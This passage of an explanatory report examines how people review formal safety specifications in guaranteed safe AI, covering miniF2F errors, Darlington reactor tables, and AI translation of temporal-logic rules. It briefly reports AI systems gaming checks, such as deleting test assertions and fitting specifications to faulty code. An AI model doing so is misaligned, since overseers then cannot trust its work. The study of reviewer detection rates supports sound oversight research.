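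The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the servers' surroundings. In guaranteed safe AI, such assumptions would belong to the world model. For example, Chapar's designers assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated in a way that can lose or duplicate messages. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. A reviewer who read only the required properties could not have found any of the 11.

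The proofs did work where they applied. In a search lasting more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, and found none. Even mature unverified systems have many such errors. The bugs that the researchers did find were in the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools. These typically amounted to a few hundred lines, a manageable amount to review, compared with tens of thousands in each system. But the study covered only three prototypes, and the researchers could not tell how many bugs they had missed.

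### Misstated theorems

Mathematicians who use Lean face the same problem as people who approve safety specifications, because a checked proof does not show that the theorem was stated as intended.

AI developers have long tested theorem-proving systems on miniF2F, a collection of 488 problems from mathematics competitions and other sources, each written in both English and a formal language. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the two versions of every problem and found errors in about 40% of the formal statements. They classed 16 problems as unprovable, 88 as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified. One problem was unprovable because a pair of parentheses was missing. The simplified statement of a 1983 Olympiad problem included the inequality to be proved but left out the second half of the question, which was to determine when the two sides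 are equal.

The 40% figure somewhat overstates how many statements had the wrong meaning. The only change in one "simplified" problem was to write each logarithm as a quotient of two others, which has the same value but is easier for software to handle.

Still, errors that made a problem easier outnumbered those that made it impossible by more than ten to one. They are also harder to notice, because a statement that is too weak can still be proved, whereas repeated failure to prove one that is too strong may lead somebody to investigate. One AI prover, Goedel-V2, solved 42 of the 45 overly easy problems in the test half of miniF2F, but only 36 after Ospanov and colleagues restored the intended difficulty. Similarly, engineers are likely to re-examine a safety rule that no useful controller can satisfy, but less likely to re-examine one that is too loose, because a controller can satisfy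 it and be certified.

Volunteers and researchers have been formalising the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that the formal statement of Problem 124 was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof. In Problem 480, the formal statement required the wrong variable to be non-zero.

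Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems, including miniF2F. They checked 10,318 statements, counting the many modified copies of each collection separately, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false. Neither figure is an error rate, because the same fault can appear in several copies and one statement can trigger several warnings. Half of the proven faults came from one collection, which declared 199 statements as axioms, so a prover can "solve" those problems by citing the statements themselves.

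Many of the warnings concerned conventions that a reader could easily overlook. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. Suppose an engineer records pressure as a natural number and writes the rule "the pressure must not rise while the valve is open" as `before − after ≥ 0`. This rule is always true. Even a rise from 5 to 8 satisfies it, because Lean evaluates 5 − 8 as 0.

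Specifications may still contain errors after careful correction. Ospanov and colleagues released two revised versions of miniF2F and said that every statement in both had a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues later reported counterexamples to three statements in each version. A false statement has no proof, so either the two teams checked different releases or one made a mistake.

AI reviewers could share the work, but so far they have made many errors. On a set of 92 problems with known labels, Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of six kinds of fault was present. It detected 91% of the faults, but the published figures imply that it also raised a false alarm about half the time when the fault was absent. The ratio this report uses to measure the value of an approval was about 0.19. That is much better than the 0.69 for programmers judging Python assertions, but the tasks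 are too different for a fair comparison. The researchers also chose these problems because others had already found faults in that material.

Ospanov and colleagues found less consistent results for an AI judge of translations from English into Lean. When a translation system had 128 attempts at each problem, its accuracy was 97% according to the judge and 66% according to human experts. The experts checked only the first attempt that Lean accepted as well-formed, so part of the gap may come from the judge having more attempts to choose from. When two translation systems had one attempt at each of the original problems, the judge was stricter than the experts.

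These audits are relevant to safety rules because in both cases a person has to compare an informal intention with a formal statement, and a machine checks everything after that. But a competition problem has a published wording and usually a known answer, while the intention behind a safety rule may be vague or disputed. Mathematicians also have a sense of how hard a problem should be, so a one-line proof of a famous conjecture makes them suspicious. People might welcome a quick proof that a reactor is safe without any such suspicion.

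Other differences would make error rates lower in a real safety review than in the mathematical benchmarks. Nobody gets hurt if a benchmark contains a mistake, and its creators may have checked hundreds of statements quickly. An organisation responsible for a reactor has much stronger reasons to check each rule, and at least one such organisation checked its rules very thoroughly.

### The Darlington reactors

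Darlington is a four-reactor nuclear power station east of Toronto. Each reactor has two independent shutdown systems (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994, *Case study*). One stops the reaction by dropping neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other by injecting a liquid. In 1982 the operator, Ontario Hydro, decided to have computers make the shutdown decisions, which no Canadian plant had done before.

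By the late 1980s the software was finished and extensively tested, but the regulator had no experience of judging whether such software was safe. It turned to the computer scientist David Parnas. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the procedure he devised for each shutdown system:

1. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a mathematical description of the required behaviour, in the form of tables. They worked from existing documents and expert knowledge of the reactor.
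2. A team of analysts turned each part of the program into a table that related its outputs directly to its inputs.
3. An independent team compared the two sets of tables and investigated whether each mathematical difference would affect behaviour.
4. The company presented the results to the regulator in a walkthrough led by an independent consultant.

This procedure requires much less imagination from a reviewer than reading a specification and signing it. People in the capture-the-flag experiments had to think of a losing plan themselves. At Darlington, a case missing from the code would appear as a difference between two tables, unless the requirements also omitted it. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) adds that the requirements document was to be written without reference to the code. This reduces the risk of copying the code's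 errors, but both could still contain the same misunderstanding of the reactor.

Lecture slides from the University of Limerick (2005), where Parnas then worked, give results for a nuclear plant that is probably Darlington. Inspectors found 218 discrepancies in software that had already undergone six years of careful testing, and only one error was found in the next 15 years of use. The slides do not separate errors in the program from errors in the requirements, or give the number of discrepancies that were dangerous.

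The review took a lot of work and delayed a power station that was otherwise ready to start, which Wassyng and colleagues call extremely costly. In 1990 the regulator granted a provisional licence that allowed no changes to the shutdown software. The regulator considered the design so hard to maintain that any change might require repeating the whole verification. Ontario Hydro had to redesign the software within a few years. If approving a single change takes that much work, a similar process could hardly keep up with AI systems that routinely revise their world models.

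For the redesign, the company wrote the requirements as tables from the start and checked the software in smaller steps. The rod-dropping system alone had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and about 40,000 lines of code, including comments. Each table had to satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: in every situation, at least one row applies.
- Disjointness: no two rows ever apply at once.

Together they ensure that exactly one row applies. Wassyng and Lawford give the example of two buttons that select or cancel a special setting for the reactor's neutron-power limit.

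| ON button | OFF button | Special setting |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

An English description might easily leave out the last row. Anyone filling in the table has to decide what happens when an operator presses both buttons, and the reviewer can then question that specific decision. The aircraft speed-mode specification described earlier left a conflict of this kind unresolved. But both conditions would still hold if the author had put "cancelled" in the last row, so meeting them doesn't show that the author made the right decision.

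The engineers also gave conditions plain-English names, such as "NOP Abnormal 1 setpoint is requested", and defined each phrase in its own table. Wassyng and Lawford report that this was decisive in persuading nuclear experts to accept the tables, because the experts could read them without much effort and the mathematics remained exact.

However, the same phrase could have different definitions at different stages. The first requirements document used the four rows above. The next one took account of the hardware. It treated a button held down for too long as stuck, and counted the special setting as requested if either button was stuck. Holding down only the OFF button therefore cancels the setting under the first definition but eventually requests it under the second. The change was meant to make the system fail safely, but a reviewer who read only the English phrase would not have seen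 it.

When the regulator reviewed the redesigned software for approval, it examined only part of the finished work, but in detail. The developers could not predict which part, so they had to do all of it well. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this method, and it is a sensible way to judge whether a team works carefully. It is much weaker for finding one particular fault, because a random tenth of the functions has only a one-in-ten chance of including the faulty one.

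### The TCAS II specification

Nancy Leveson's research group had to persuade a similar audience when it wrote a formal specification of TCAS II, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, in the early 1990s. Many of the reviewers were aviation experts without training in logic. The group first wrote the conditions as logical formulas, but these reviewers found them hard to read, so the group replaced them with tables. Zimmerman and colleagues later compared this kind of table with formulas and diagrams.

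Leveson's group concluded that people who were neither computer scientists nor mathematicians could read and review the TCAS II specification. This is the designers' own account, and it doesn't report what share of the errors reviewers found. The review also showed that internal events caused problems, and the group dropped them from its next language. Both at Darlington and in the TCAS II project, experts changed the notation to suit the reviewers.

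### Errors that nobody has found

None of these records gives a detection rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many errors the reviewers missed. The inspectors of the nuclear software found 218 discrepancies, but their record when they finished would have been the same whether they had missed about two (a detection rate of 99%) or another 218 (a rate of 50%).

Years of successful use are reassuring but don't prove that a specification is correct. Shutdown software runs constantly, but real emergencies are rare, so ordinary operation may never test the rules that matter most. IronFleet's servers would also have handled duplicates correctly as long as nobody changed those seven lines.

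Ospanov and colleagues examined every problem in miniF2F, so their audit provides an estimate of how many approved statements were faulty, which most records lack. That error rate alone doesn't show how much the original approval helped, because this also depends on how many of the drafts were faulty. If 40% of the drafts were faulty, the same share as among the approved statements, approval changed nothing and the approval ratio was 1. If 80% were faulty, approval lowered the odds of an error from 4 to about 0.67, and the ratio was 0.17.

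False alarms are recorded even less often, because when a reviewer rejects a correct specification, the author usually just rewrites or explains it. To measure its reviewers' accuracy, an organisation would have to keep every draft and have someone else examine a sample of both the approved and the rejected ones.

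## Re-approving a specification that an AI has translated into new variables

Suppose the pressure vessel's engineers adopt a more detailed world model. The old model had one variable for the relief valve, `valve_open`. The new one has two: `open_commanded`, which is true while the controller is signalling the valve to open, and `flow_confirmed`, which is true while a sensor detects gas leaving through the valve. The new model can therefore represent a jammed valve, which the old one could not. The valve rule that somebody approved years ago, `G(high_pressure → F valve_open)`, now refers to a variable that no longer exists. An AI system rewrites the rule, and a person has to decide whether to accept the new version.

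### One sentence, three formulas

The AI system could plausibly propose any of these:

- `G(high_pressure → F open_commanded)`
- `G(high_pressure → F flow_confirmed)`
- `high_pressure → F flow_confirmed`

"If the pressure is high, the valve eventually opens" passably summarizes each formula in English, so a reviewer who relies on the summary could approve any of them. But the formulas give different results on the traces below, in which the last state repeats forever.

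| Trace | What happens | Command version | Flow version | Flow version without G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {high_pressure} {open_commanded} {} | The controller signals a jammed valve | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| {high_pressure} {flow_confirmed} {} | An operator opens the valve by hand | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| {} {high_pressure} {} | The pressure rises later and nothing responds | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |

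The jammed valve separates the command version from both flow versions, and the late rise in pressure separates the two flow versions from each other.

Most people would probably choose the flow version, because sending a signal to a jammed valve doesn't relieve any pressure. But the person who approved the old rule may have meant it as a rule for the controller and relied on regular inspections to catch jams. In the old model, commanding the valve and opening it were the same event, so no one can tell from the old formula or any old trace which of the two the approver cared about.

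### Approving a map instead of a formula

To compare these formulas with the old rule, software needs a map h, which defines the old variables in terms of the new ones and so turns each state of the new model into a state of the old one. Applied to every state in turn, it converts a new trace into an old trace. For example, h might copy `high_pressure` and make `valve_open` true exactly when `flow_confirmed` is true. A translation is faithful if, for every trace t that the new model allows,

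t satisfies the new formula ⇔ h(t) satisfies the old formula

Under this map, the trace with the jammed valve becomes {high_pressure} {} {}, which violates the old rule. The command version accepts that trace, so it is not faithful. The version without G gives the wrong result on the trace where pressure rises late. The flow version gives the same result as the old rule on every trace.

Software can replace each old variable in the old formula with its definition, so nobody has to try the traces one by one. The resulting formula is true of t exactly when the old formula is true of h(t), because the map handles each state separately and the temporal operators depend only on which conditions hold in which states. Here, substitution produces the flow version directly. If the AI system proposes a different wording, software can search for a trace on which the proposal and the substituted formula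 disagree. For LTL with a finite list of true-or-false variables, this search always either finds such a trace or proves that none exists. It can be slow for long formulas, but single rules are usually short.

The person then needs to approve only the map. If 200 rules use 30 variables between them, the person reviews 30 definitions instead of 200 translations. The definitions should also be easier to examine, because the examples that distinguish them are single states. For instance, a reviewer can decide whether the valve counts as open when the controller has signalled it but no gas is flowing, or when gas is flowing without a signal. Two new variables have four combinations, so a reviewer can check them all in a table like those at Darlington. A tool like PICK, which has people judge examples, could present the same cases. Nobody appears to have tested whether people judge such definitions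 more reliably than they judge formulas.

Small differences between definitions still matter. If `valve_open` means that both new variables are true, substitution gives `G(high_pressure → F(open_commanded and flow_confirmed))`. This is stricter than requiring both the command version and the flow version. In the trace `{high_pressure} {open_commanded} {flow_confirmed} {}`, the command lasts one state and flow follows in the next. The trace satisfies both simpler versions but violates the stricter one because the command and the flow never occur in the same state.

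Without an agreed mapping between the variables of two specifications, there may be no way to define what would make them equivalent. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) covers a related logic for describing what groups of agents can bring about. The paper used an AI judge to compare formulas that didn't match exactly. It treats a formal equivalence check as ill-posed because each formula took its variable names from an English request, and no shared model connected the names.

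In some languages, a complete check is impossible even with a map. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, asked language models to write preconditions and postconditions as Python functions. No program can decide in general whether two such functions are equivalent, so the researchers compared them on tests. Adding automatically generated tests to the handwritten ones exposed wrong answers that had previously passed. Equivalence is also undecidable for some versions of STL with exact deadlines in continuous time.

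A change in the time step also complicates the map. If the new model has ten states for each old one, `X valve_open` has to refer to the tenth state from now, and a map that handles one state at a time can't express this.

### Splits, merges and redefinitions

Replacing `valve_open` with two variables is a split. One definition then has to serve every rule that mentions the valve, including the rule that it must stay shut during a fire, `G(fire → not valve_open)`. A cautious engineer might want the pressure rule to require both a signal and a flow, and the fire rule to forbid either:

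- `G(high_pressure → F(open_commanded and flow_confirmed))`
- `G(fire → not (open_commanded or flow_confirmed))`

No single map justifies both formulas, because "open" is translated using "and" in one and "or" in the other. A faithfulness check would reject at least one of them, although both use the cautious reading. People therefore need a way to accept deliberate departures from the map and record the reason. A loose definition of "open" also weakens the pressure rule but tightens the fire rule, so reviewers need to see where the rules use a definition to judge how risky it is.

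Merging old variables into one causes a different problem. Suppose the old model distinguished the relief valve, which sends gas up a stack, from a maintenance vent, which releases it into the room, but the new model has only `gas_released`. The new trace {high_pressure} {gas_released} {} corresponds to both an old trace where the relief valve opened, which satisfies the valve rule, and one where only the vent opened, which violates it. Any formula in the new variables has the same truth value for both, so the valve rule has no faithful translation.

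Software can detect a merge like this by searching for two old traces that have different verdicts but look the same in the new model, but it can't determine how to resolve the merge. `G(high_pressure → F gas_released)` would permit venting gas into the room. A strict translation, which accepts a new trace only if every corresponding old trace satisfies the rule, reduces to `G(not high_pressure)` because any release might have come from the vent. The engineers would probably do better to restore the missing distinction in the model.

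The hardest change to notice is a redefinition of a variable that keeps its name. Suppose `high_pressure` used to mean at least 8 bar and now means at least 10. If the map copies the variable, software will certify the unchanged formula as faithful. Yet a vessel that stays at 9 bar with its valve shut violates the old rule and satisfies the new one. If the new model records the pressure as a number, the map can define the old variable as `pressure ≥ 8`, and the check will catch the difference. If the model records only whether the pressure is at least 10 bar, it can't distinguish 5 bar from 9 bar, so the map can't recover the old variable. Someone therefore has to compare the definitions of all the variables, including those whose names haven't changed.

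If the redefinition is deliberate, perhaps because the company has installed a stronger vessel, a faithful translation would preserve an outdated limit. If the new model also includes a new kind of failure, such as a broken flow sensor, the map has to count the valve as open or shut in states that the old approver never considered.

The reviewer also has less protection if the AI system writes the map as well as the formulas. The AI could easily define `valve_open` as `open_commanded`, since both names contain "open". Software would then produce a valid proof that the command version is faithful. A reviewer who saw the certificate might feel safer than one who saw only the formula, although neither would have any evidence about jammed valves. The mistake would also affect every rule that mentions the valve. A second AI system could draft a map independently, and software could list the states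 on which the two maps disagree, but models with similar training might make the same mistake.

### How often models mistranslate

No study appears to have measured how often AI systems make errors when they move an approved formula from one world model to another. The closest evidence comes from *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which tested separate steps in translating English into LTL. In one test, a system received a sentence with placeholders, such as "prop 1 until prop 2", and had to write the formula. In another, a model had to match phrases to the state variables of a particular world. The table shows the best result for each step.

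| | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula correct, with placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every phrase matched to the right variable | 69% | 51% | 13% |
| Whole translation | 54% | 60% | 46% |

The best system did well on the logic, using a model trained for that task. The models did much worse on the matching step, which resembles writing a map. Even the scores in the bottom row are probably too high. In the warehouse, 46% of whole translations counted as correct, although only 13% of the matchings were entirely right. The whole-translation scores are almost identical to the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on two sample traces, and a formula with a wrong variable can pass such a test by chance.

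These results may not apply to current systems. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini did the matching, and some of the warehouse phrases were deliberately roundabout, such as "glass for alcoholic beverage" for `wine_glass`. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) seems to conflict with these results, but it tested models on extracting phrases from sentences, which is easier than deciding which existing variable a phrase refers to. On 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, models were good at extracting the basic propositions but poor at combining them, and read "unless" as "not" where it meant "until".

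In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested newer models on 15 requirements from real software documents. Six models translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 was right most often, at 83%, and GPT-5-mini least often, at 63%. About a quarter of all the formulas were wrong.

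Many of the errors were of the dangerous kind. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. One requirement allowed manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17% of the translations were right. GPT-5-mini wrote a formula of this form:

`G((automatic and not condition_1 and not condition_2) → X override_permitted)`

This formula requires the system to permit an override in normal circumstances but does not forbid one under the two conditions. If either condition holds, the left side is false, so the formula is satisfied whatever happens. Checking the formula phrase by phrase would not reveal this gap.

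Another 29 errors were badly formed propositions, such as several behaviours combined in one variable. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model its variables in advance, which would fix the map first, but they did not test this.

Automatic checks on a formula's form do little to show whether it has the intended meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86% of a specialised translator's outputs were well-formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 28% had the intended meaning. General models from 2024 scored between 7% and 15% on the same test. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised a compact model's accuracy from 7% to 40% by using examples and grammar checks. These scores differ from Newcomb and Ochoa's partly because the models were older or smaller and the test sentences were different.

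Models can also alter a specification they are supposed to preserve. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to add the annotations needed to verify 303 C functions. The models changed the intended meaning of the preconditions and postconditions in 8% of cases.

A faulty program can lead a model to write a faulty specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models English requirements together with programs that violated them. Each model produced a specification classed as faithful for about a quarter of the programs. That is a cautious estimate, because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode and could not classify 42% of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications. Some of the wrong specifications described what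 the faulty program did instead of what it was required to do. An AI system that has access to the new controller while translating the valve rule might likewise fit the rule to the controller. Hiding the controller from the system would reduce this risk.

Passing verification is also weak evidence that a specification is correct. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 AI-written and tool-written specifications for Java programs, all of which a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they placed no condition on the result. Only 35.6% both accepted most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

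Models do far better when software can show them their mistakes. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on 110 Dafny programs with test assertions that the specifications had to be strong enough to prove. Together, the models succeeded on 51% of the programs at the first attempt and on 98% after repeated repairs. The researchers had to forbid shortcuts such as deleting the assertions. A specification can also pass a few tests and still be incomplete. With an approved map, the faithfulness check could provide the same kind of feedback while covering every trace. The AI system would receive a trace on which its formula was wrong and try again. The remaining risk would then be mostly in the map, which has no equivalent test.

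### What an approval adds

Where no machine check is available, only the reviewer can catch a wrong translation. If reviewers did as well as programmers judging AI-written Python assertions, who caught 49% of the wrong ones and rejected 26% of the correct ones, they would approve 51% of wrong translations and 74% of correct ones. Approval would then lower a translation's chance of being wrong from 10% to only about 7%.

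A whole specification has to be right in every rule, which is much harder to achieve. Suppose it has 100 rules and the AI system mistranslates 2% of them. Without a review, the chance that every rule is correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. With the review, the chance that no wrong rule gets approved is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.51)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36%

The reviewer also rejects about 26 correct rules and about one wrong one, so nearly all of the rejections are mistakes.

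The 36% overstates how well the process works, because it is for a specification with 27 of its rules missing. The system still needs its valve rule, even if a reviewer misreads and rejects it. Suppose the AI system redrafts every rejected rule, with the same error rate, until the reviewer approves it. About 1.4% of the final rules will be wrong, and the chance that all 100 are right will be only 25%, roughly double the chance without review.

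To have a 95% chance of approving no wrong rule on the first pass, the reviewer would need to catch about 97% of wrong rules. If the reviewer still caught 49%, the AI system would have to cut its error rate from 2% to about 0.1%. A machine check with a correct map might achieve that, but the models' unaided error rates are far higher. If a quarter of the translations were wrong, this reviewer would approve about 13 wrong rules for every 100 translated.

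All these figures assume that errors in the rules are independent and that missing one error makes the reviewer no more likely to miss the next. A shared map breaks this assumption. In the extreme case, all 100 rules depend on one definition, which is wrong 2% of the time and makes every rule wrong when it is. The average error rate is still 2%, but the chance that every rule is correct before any review is 98%. If the reviewer judges the definition once and catches an error 49% of the time, the chance of approving a wrong rule is 1%, compared with 64% in the independent case, but a missed error means that all 100 approved rules are wrong.

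Real specifications will fall between these extremes. The rates also come from a different task, in which the wrong assertions were too strict. A reviewer might do better on a short definition, or worse on a rule that is too loose.

### Disagreement about the human check

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI, such as Ammann, place people at this point in the process to save human attention for what only people can judge.

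*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, makes a similar argument for ordinary software. Engineers would write, review and refine the specification, and AI systems would regenerate the code, which nobody would need to read line by line. Because few engineers can read traditional formal notations, the specification uses English with light mathematics. When the case study added scheduled and recurring transfers, the transfer operation grew substantially, but the central safety property and its proof did not. This is a good argument for reviewing specifications instead of code, since one approval can outlast many changes to a program. The argument is weaker when the world model changes, because the variables in the property may then change too.

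Lahiri calls validation the central bottleneck and wants software to do as much of it as possible. Automated quality measures found five faults in a set of expert-labelled specifications: three wrong labels and two inconsistencies from copying and pasting. When software must consult the user, Lahiri wants each question to settle as much as possible, and would rank specifications by how many bugs they are likely to prevent. For the pressure vessel, this would mean asking about the jammed valve before asking anyone to approve a formula. However, the automated measures rely on tests with known answers, which are easy to write for a function that sorts a list but much harder for a safety rule whose owners haven't decided what they want. Lahiri also lists changes to existing software among the open problems, because the intent then includes the old specifications as well as the request.

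The experiments by Siu, Kaufman, Prasad and their colleagues give sceptics good reason to doubt that people can re-approve a translated specification by reading its formulas. A sceptic could go further and argue that a weak review does harm, because other people are less likely to check a specification once someone has signed it, and the signer takes the blame if it is wrong.

Supporters can answer that the Darlington reviewers were specialists with good tables and far more time than the participants in these experiments. But a review that slow could not keep up with a world model that changes every month. The argument for a human check is therefore stronger when the reviewer has only a short map to approve than when there are hundreds of translated formulas. In both cases, its strength depends on the reviewer's detection rate, which an organisation can measure.

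### Planting known-wrong translations

The organisation would measure it by mixing known-wrong translations into the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Software can make them from correct formulas by dropping a G, replacing `flow_confirmed` with `open_commanded` or reversing an implication. It must then confirm that each altered formula differs in meaning from the original, because some changes don't affect the meaning. Mistakes that AI systems have made, such as the override formula from Newcomb and Ochoa's test, would be even better.

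Measuring a reviewer's false alarm rate requires translations known to be correct. Software can produce these by rewriting a formula without changing its meaning. For example, `not F(high_pressure and G(not flow_confirmed))` is equivalent to the flow version. If real errors are rare, the rate at which the reviewer rejects real translations is also a good estimate. A reviewer who rejects 27% of real translations when only 2% are wrong must be raising false alarms on at least 25% of all the translations.

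A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 20 of 40 planted errors has a measured rate of 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. Catching all 40 would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 93%. To establish the 97% needed for the 100-rule specification, the reviewer would have to catch about 115 in a row. These figures combine all kinds of error, and a reviewer may be much better at catching some kinds than others.

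Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer rejects 15 of 20 planted errors and finds six real ones, the detection rate is about 75%. That suggests there were eight real errors in all, and the reviewer approved two of them. The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, which is likely when software has already removed the obvious real errors.

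Planting errors in real work gives a more realistic estimate of the share reviewers miss than a separate exam does, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. But adding 40 planted errors to 1,000 translations that already contain 20 wrong ones raises the error rate from 2% to almost 6%, which may make the reviewer more alert. An organisation that wants to rely on the measured rate should therefore keep planting errors permanently. It also needs a sealed list of the planted errors and an automatic step that removes them before anyone uses the specification, since a planted error that reached the verifier would be as dangerous as a real one.

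Where an approved map and a complete machine check exist, there is little reason to test people on formulas, so the planted errors should be wrong definitions. These are harder to produce than wrong formulas, because software can show that two definitions differ but not which one is right. The organisation would have to start with variables whose meaning its engineers have already settled, for example from wiring diagrams and tests on the real valve, and replace the correct definitions with slightly wrong ones, such as a command instead of a confirmed flow, or 10 bar instead of 8.
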